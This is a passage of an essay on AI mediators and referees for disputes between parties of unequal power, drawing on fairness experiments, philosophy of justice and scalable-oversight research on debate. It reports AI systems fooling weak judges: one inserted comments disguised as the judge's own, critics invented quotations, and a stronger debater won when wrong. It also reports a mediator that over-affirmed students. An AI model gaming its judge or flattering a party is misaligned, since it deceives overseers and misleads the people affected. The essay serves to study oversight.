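However, 37% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Students who had talked to the AI cared slightly more about the disputed issues afterward, while those who had talked to a professional cared less and so may have been readier to compromise. Revised instructions reduced the AI's rate of affirmation to 17%. Such affirmation seems likely to hurt the less experienced party most. A firm with a thousand past cases knows what its position is worth, but a customer who hears only encouragement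 may turn down a good offer.

### Training an AI to share money

The mediator discussed so far has to work within the parties' disagreement points. A system that controls the money can compensate for inequality directly. Two experiments from before the current generation of models tested what people think of such compensation.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller number (in some groups, everyone received 10). Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three simple rules share it very differently:

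| How the referee shares the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins each contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Sharing by fraction handicaps richer players, since a coin from a player with two counts five times as much as a coin from a player with ten. It also gives the richest player a reason to stop contributing, because they put in 5 and got 2.5 back. In the experiment, the richest players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

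Koster and colleagues trained an AI referee to win votes from simulated players that imitated human ones. Real people then tried the AI and each of the simple rules, and voted between them. The AI had learned to share roughly by fraction, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 66% of votes against equal sharing, 61% against sharing by coins and 54.5% against sharing by fraction. When inequality was greatest, it did no better than sharing by fraction. It also won 62% of votes against people who had trained for about an hour as referees.

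A second AI, trained on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings, went further and paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, everybody got less, and 57% of people preferred the first AI. The same could happen to an AI referee that firms are free to refuse. If it favours customers too much, firms will stop using it, and customers will lose both the cheap arbitration and the advantage it gave them.

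However, votes are a poor guide to who owes $4,000. The game had no right answer apart from what the players thought fair, and the poorer players held three of the four votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way could let a majority override a minority. A firm with a thousand customers would lose every such vote, even over customers who never cancelled.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, removed self-interest from the choice instead of counting votes. They used the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fair principles when they don't know what position they will have. Across five studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game with fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Each chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or maximize the total harvest, which meant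 helping the players who already had the most. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the assistant that helps the worst-off. In the second study, participants later chose again from a position in which helping the worst-off would put them at a disadvantage. Of those who had first chosen that assistant without knowing their field, 66% chose it again, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

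The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. An operator who surveys the public about an AI referee could therefore influence the answers through the wording. The choice was also about whom an assistant should help, and nobody in the game had a claim against anyone else. The findings therefore support giving weaker parties an agent more than they support giving them a better result.

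*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which each round's shares affected the resources available in future rounds. A referee handed out resources from a common pool over 40 rounds, and players chose how much to return. Equal shares usually led players to take without giving back until the pool was empty. When shares depended on what each player had returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part, because a player who returned nothing received nothing more to return.

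An AI referee did better on both counts. It cut off players who returned little, but only briefly, and was more generous when the pool was full. Players' total winnings were about 150% higher than under the best simple rule, with less inequality than when shares depended on past returns. A simpler version that people could understand was even more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) similarly reports that rules that adapted to circumstances worked better than fixed ones in simulations. When a marketplace penalises sellers or customers after a dispute, short penalties seem wiser than permanent ones, which can shut out people who would have recovered.

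*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this line of research and describes it as largely a proof of concept, not ready for real decisions about wealth. It warns, among other things, that a rule an AI has learned from ordinary people's behaviour comes with no guarantee against strategic players, and that somebody could train an agent specifically to exploit it. People who know that the system is learning from them could also change their behaviour to influence the rule. These tactics would be available to a firm with a thousand disputes and a strong agent, but not to a customer with one dispute.

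## Very large gaps: enhanced and ordinary agents, and outclassed referees

With a decent agent and a referee who asks the right questions, a customer can probably hold their own against a better-equipped firm. That may not be true if the firm's agent is so capable that neither the customer's agent nor the referee can follow its arguments. A similar gap could open between people if gene editing or brain implants made some of them far more intelligent than others. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether justice applies between parties that unequal. AI researchers have worked on the more practical problem of how a weak judge can get the truth out of two strong systems.

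### Does justice depend on equal power?

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us. He thought that we should treat them gently but "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and that they could own nothing. Hume held that people keep property rules because everyone gains from them, and creatures that can't resist us have nothing to offer in return for our restraint.

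Hume's argument is risky to apply, because the stronger side is a poor judge of whether the weaker side counts. Hume himself wrote that Europeans had imagined they stood in this position towards the "Indians", and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) turned the idea into bargaining theory. In Gauthier's account, moral rules are the ones that self-interested people would accept because each does better with them than without. For two parties, his way of dividing the gains gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but he also required that neither party's starting point include anything it gained by making the other worse off. In the earlier bargain over $100, the firm expected to keep $60 without a settlement, and $30 of that legally belonged to the customer. Under Gauthier's condition the firm would probably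 start from $30 and the customer from $70, so the customer would get the full $70.

This protects only people who have something to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Customers are protected for now because firms want their money. If enhanced people or their agents could do everything better for themselves, ordinary people might lose that protection.

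Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), took this result as a reason to reject the approach. Most people think justice matters especially when power is very unequal, so a theory on which justice lapses in those cases is not a theory of justice. Barry preferred to ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject. A weak party can reasonably reject a rule that lets the strong take its property, whether or not it can resist.

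Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories of this kind confuse the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Even if only some people can negotiate the rules, the rules can still be for everyone. She listed ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, such as health, practical reason and some control over one's surroundings, and held that everyone has a claim to a minimum of each, whatever they contribute.

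Allen Buchanan criticized the link between justice and contribution on different grounds, arguing that whether people can contribute depends on the form of cooperation that others have chosen. He compared this to choosing a card game for a group that includes a young child. The child can't play if the adults pick bridge, but can play a simpler game. A firm that writes a contract only a very strong agent can understand has made a similar choice to the adults who pick bridge, so it shouldn't be able to argue that the customer isn't capable of taking part.

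Hume and Gauthier explain why the strong would go along with any of this, which the others leave open. Firms that can refuse to use an AI referee also need a reason to accept it. The referee can protect a party with no bargaining power only if somebody else, such as a legislature, makes the firm take part.

### Greater abilities or a higher status?

Enhanced people might claim to matter more, as well as to be more capable. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan argued that the moral status of a person works like a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons and answer for their actions has reached it, and being much better at these things does not raise their status, just as a genius today has no stronger right to life than anyone else.

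The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that our failure to imagine a status above personhood is weak evidence that there is none, since a sheep can't form any idea of what it is to be a person. But a referee in a billing dispute can leave this question open, because a firm that owes a customer $4,000 owes the money however important its owners are.

Buchanan's more worrying point is that unenhanced people could lose legal rights. The law lets competent adults run their own affairs, and it sets competence at a level that most adults reach. A mostly enhanced society might raise that level, and people who now sign contracts and bring lawsuits could then have the legal position of children. This could happen without anyone denying their equal status, since children have it too.

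### Equal litigant or ward?

These views would give a referee quite different instructions.

| View | What the referee should do | Standing of the weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Urge the stronger side to be kind | None, if it truly can't resist |
| Gauthier | Enforce terms that leave both sides better off, from a fair starting point | Equal litigant, if it has something to offer |
| Barry | Apply rules that the weaker side couldn't reasonably reject | Equal litigant |
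| Nussbaum | Make sure the weaker side can use its rights in practice | Equal litigant with support; a guardian only as a last resort |
| Buchanan | Keep the procedure simple enough for both sides to take part | Equal litigant, as long as nobody raises the bar for competence |

English law has a sensible test for when someone needs a guardian. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a court starts by presuming that a person can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Others must try to help them decide before concluding that they can't. A party who lacks the capacity to conduct a case gets a "litigation friend", who conducts it for them.

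A person who can't follow the other side's tax barrister can still pass this test. Clients need to understand the stakes and their options, and they leave the technical argument to a lawyer. A customer facing a superhuman agent is in the same position, and so needs a stronger advocate rather than a guardian. An advocate follows the customer's instructions, while a guardian could accept a settlement the customer would have refused.

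The distinction becomes less clear as the gap widens. If the customer can't check anything the advocate says, the advocate's explanation largely determines the decision. Nussbaum favoured arrangements like the Swedish mentor, who acts only with the person's consent and leaves their civil rights intact. An AI advocate could work like this by describing the choice in terms the customer can weigh, such as $1,800 now or a 60% chance of $4,000 in a month. A second, independent agent could check the 60% estimate.

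### Debate before a weaker judge

A different problem arises when the parties are more capable than the referee. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two strong systems argue for opposite answers in short statements, and a weaker judge picks the winner. If one side lies, the other points to the lie, and the argument narrows until it reaches a step that the judge can check without solving the whole problem. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

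Irving and colleagues say, though, that the debaters must be roughly matched in ability, because a much stronger one could lie in ways that the other can't refute. Researchers can match them by using the same model on both sides, but a referee can't, because the parties bring their own agents. Irving and colleagues also mention bonus points like those the second player gets in the board game Go, but to offset the order of speaking rather than a difference in skill.

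Early experiments made the judge weaker by hiding information from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about a short story that the judge hadn't read. Debate raised the share of questions that AI judges answered correctly from 48% to 76%, and the share for human judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not, so the judge always had some verified evidence.

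Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended this to nine tasks. Debate still helped most judges when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information but was less able, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge decide alone, and the weakest judge did worse with debate. This fits the idea, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from earlier work, that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help it.

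Results from 2026 are better, at least for some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether the solution was right, and a weaker judge ruled on the solution. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last column covers the debates that the judge got right.

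| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

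Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the critic instead. The smaller gpt-oss model checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

The size of the gap between judge and debater doesn't seem to be what matters most, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini 3 Flash still gained 14 points even though it could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement, so a referee may need only one good objection from each side.

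Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied strong models that learn from a weak judge's verdicts over a long period, as a firm's agent could over a thousand disputes. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed high. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

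The critic also learned to fool the judge. It won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Adding a rebuttal round helped, although the rebuttals also used many capital letters.

Using a human judge would not obviously solve the problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates about unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. Weighted voting by a group reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most others had no comparable gain.

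People are also vulnerable to psychological tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side's case exploited a cognitive bias. Only 2 of the 8 judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges is a very small sample, but the advice to look for contradictions is easy to follow.

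### When the debaters are mismatched

Few experiments have tested debaters of clearly unequal strength in cases with a known right answer, though this is the situation an AI referee should worry about most. All the accuracy figures above come from debates where the same model played both sides. Suttle and Lillis matched strong advocates against weak ones, but in appeals where either answer was defensible, so they couldn't count mistakes.

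The closest thing to a direct test is a tournament that Khan and colleagues ran to rate their debaters. In its most lopsided match, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 86.5% of debates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each side defended the right answer half the time. Even if Claude won every debate in which it was right, it also won at least 73% of those in which it was wrong. The judge therefore picked the right answer at most 63.5% of the time, compared with about 76% when two equally strong debaters argued over a similar set of questions.

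Two weaker judges read the same debates and gave Claude 78.7% and 70.5%. A judge that is better at recognising a good argument can therefore favour the stronger debater more, so using a better judge may not solve the problem. This result comes from one match and old models, so somebody should repeat the test with current ones. An operator could do this with little effort, using closed disputes in which a recording later settled the facts.

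Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between debaters and judge instead. They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the supervised system is 400 Elo points ahead of the judge. (In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.) In their data, success depended on the judge's ability and very little on the debaters', but the two debaters in each debate were copies of the same model.

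### Arguments that nobody can check

Even equally capable debaters may be unable to expose a false argument. Suppose a firm bills a customer $4,000 for computing time, using a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The customer's agent is sure the total is wrong because the customer used no computing time that month, but neither side can find the faulty step. If the agent has to challenge a single step, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the faulty one. The referee will almost certainly find nothing wrong with the challenged step and rule for the firm.

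Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes that the opponent give probabilities for all the steps together instead of naming the faulty one. The customer's agent could then say that each step is 99.9% likely to be right but that they can't all be right. The firm's agent would have to show where those estimates go wrong. This is a mathematical result that holds only under certain assumptions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

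A referee can use the basic idea without the mathematics by letting a party challenge the conclusion directly. A log showing that the customer's account was idle all month is good evidence against the bill, even if nobody finds the faulty step.

### What a referee can do when argument fails

The most useful step is to limit each side to claims the referee can check, such as a quotation from a document or a calculation it can rerun. The referee has to enforce this limit strictly, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges at first believed fake quotations as readily as genuine ones, and stopped only after stricter instructions. The referee could also ask the parties to settle their disagreement step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.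 With mismatched parties, however, the stronger agent might talk the weaker one into conceding.

Some true claims will fail such a test. A bank's fraud detector may be right about a payment for reasons nobody can put into words, because it learned them from millions of transactions. The referee can't check the reasoning, but it can look at how often the detector was right about old payments now known to be fraudulent or legitimate.

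If one side's case still rests on an argument that the referee can't check, that side should bear the burden of proving it. This will usually be the stronger side, since weak agents rarely produce such arguments. Giving the weaker side an equally strong advocate restores the equal ability that debate relies on, but it won't help if an argument is obfuscated or the judge only summarises what it hears.

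The referee can also decline to decide. Irving and colleagues wrote of human judges that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Khan and colleagues' human judges gave a confidence level with each answer. If they had answered only when they were at least 75% confident, they would have answered 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 650 answers with 39 mistakes. Their overall accuracy was about 88%, so roughly 81 more mistakes would have been among the other 350 questions. Passing those questions to a better judge would have caught two thirds of all the mistakes.

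A Roman judge could decline to decide a case by swearing that it was not clear to him (*non liquet*). Modern legal systems mostly forbid this. Article 4 of the French Civil Code, for instance, treats a judge's refusal to rule because the law is silent or obscure as a denial of justice. When the facts are in doubt, a judge can normally still rule against the party that has the burden of proof. But this requires the judge to be able to tell whether that party has proved its case, which an outclassed referee can't do.

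Declining to decide also favors one side, because it leaves the money where it is. If the firm has already taken the $4,000, its agent gains by making the case impossible to follow. The operator should therefore hold the money until a more capable referee or a human specialist has decided, and charge the review to whichever side made it necessary. The same rule should apply to a customer whose free agent files 3,000 pages.

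A referee that has been fooled will often be confident, so low confidence can't be the only trigger for taking disputes away from it. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the model learned to fool it. An operator could watch for similar changes. It could also mix in old cases with known answers and planted errors, and stop giving the referee any type of dispute in which it misses too many of them.

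When there is nobody better to pass the case to, the referee can fall back on Buchanan's simpler card game and enforce only what both sides could have understood when they made the deal. If the customer, the referee and every available specialist are unable to understand a pricing formula, the firm can charge only the price shown on the page where the customer clicked "accept".
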